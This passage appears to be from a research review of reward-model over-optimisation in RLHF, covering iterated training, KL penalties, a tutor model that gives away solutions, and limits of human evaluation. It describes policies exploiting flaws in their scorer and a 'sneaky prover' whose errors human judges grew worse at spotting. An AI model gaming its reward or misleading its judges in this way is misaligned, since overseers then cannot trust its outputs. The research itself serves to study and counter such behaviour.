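In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models, and the gains faded after the third. Every design they tried left some over-optimisation. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds helped most. Restarting the policy from its original weights was reliable, while policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early damage. Kirchner and colleagues' game also restarts its models and keeps old solutions. In *Efficiently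 Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, updating a substitute reward brought it back into line with the expert. But when the substitute had learned only from numerical scores, the policy over-optimised it again within 200 steps every time. A substitute that had also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

Retraining also needs an error to correct, such as a verifier accepting a wrong solution, which a label can reveal. A student that copies a leaked answer gives the right answer, so more training on correct answers would not discourage the copying.

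A KL penalty against a reference model works best on text that the starting helper would almost never write. Raising a behaviour's probability from q to p costs a divergence of at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Raising the probability of gibberish from one in a trillion to 90 percent requires a KL divergence of about 24.5 nats from the starting model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' untrained tutor already gave away the solution in 29 percent of conversations, and raising that to 90 percent can require as little as 0.8 nats. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent this would also block most useful learning. Wahi makes the general point that risks can't be ranked by distance from the starting model alone, because a small change may be enough to exploit a flaw in the scorer.

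Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45, while the logged divergence rose only from 0.001 to 0.007. If those figures are averages per token, as is common in GRPO software, the total divergence for a 300-token answer was about 2 by step 45, which is still modest.

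Trials with people are the only direct test of whether people benefit, provided they measure the right outcome. For tutoring, the right outcome is how well students later solve new problems without the tutor. For oversight, it is whether people accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones. Ratings are not enough, because a persuasive text can be rated highly without being correct. People also seem to share some of the weak model's blind spots. In Kirchner and colleagues' pilot, human judges grew worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors.

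The number of judgements required also limits human testing. A study needs roughly 1,560 independent judgements per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in judges' accuracy from 50 to 55 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. A laboratory can pay for that many at a few checkpoints but not after every update, so it has to use cheaper tests to choose which checkpoints people judge.
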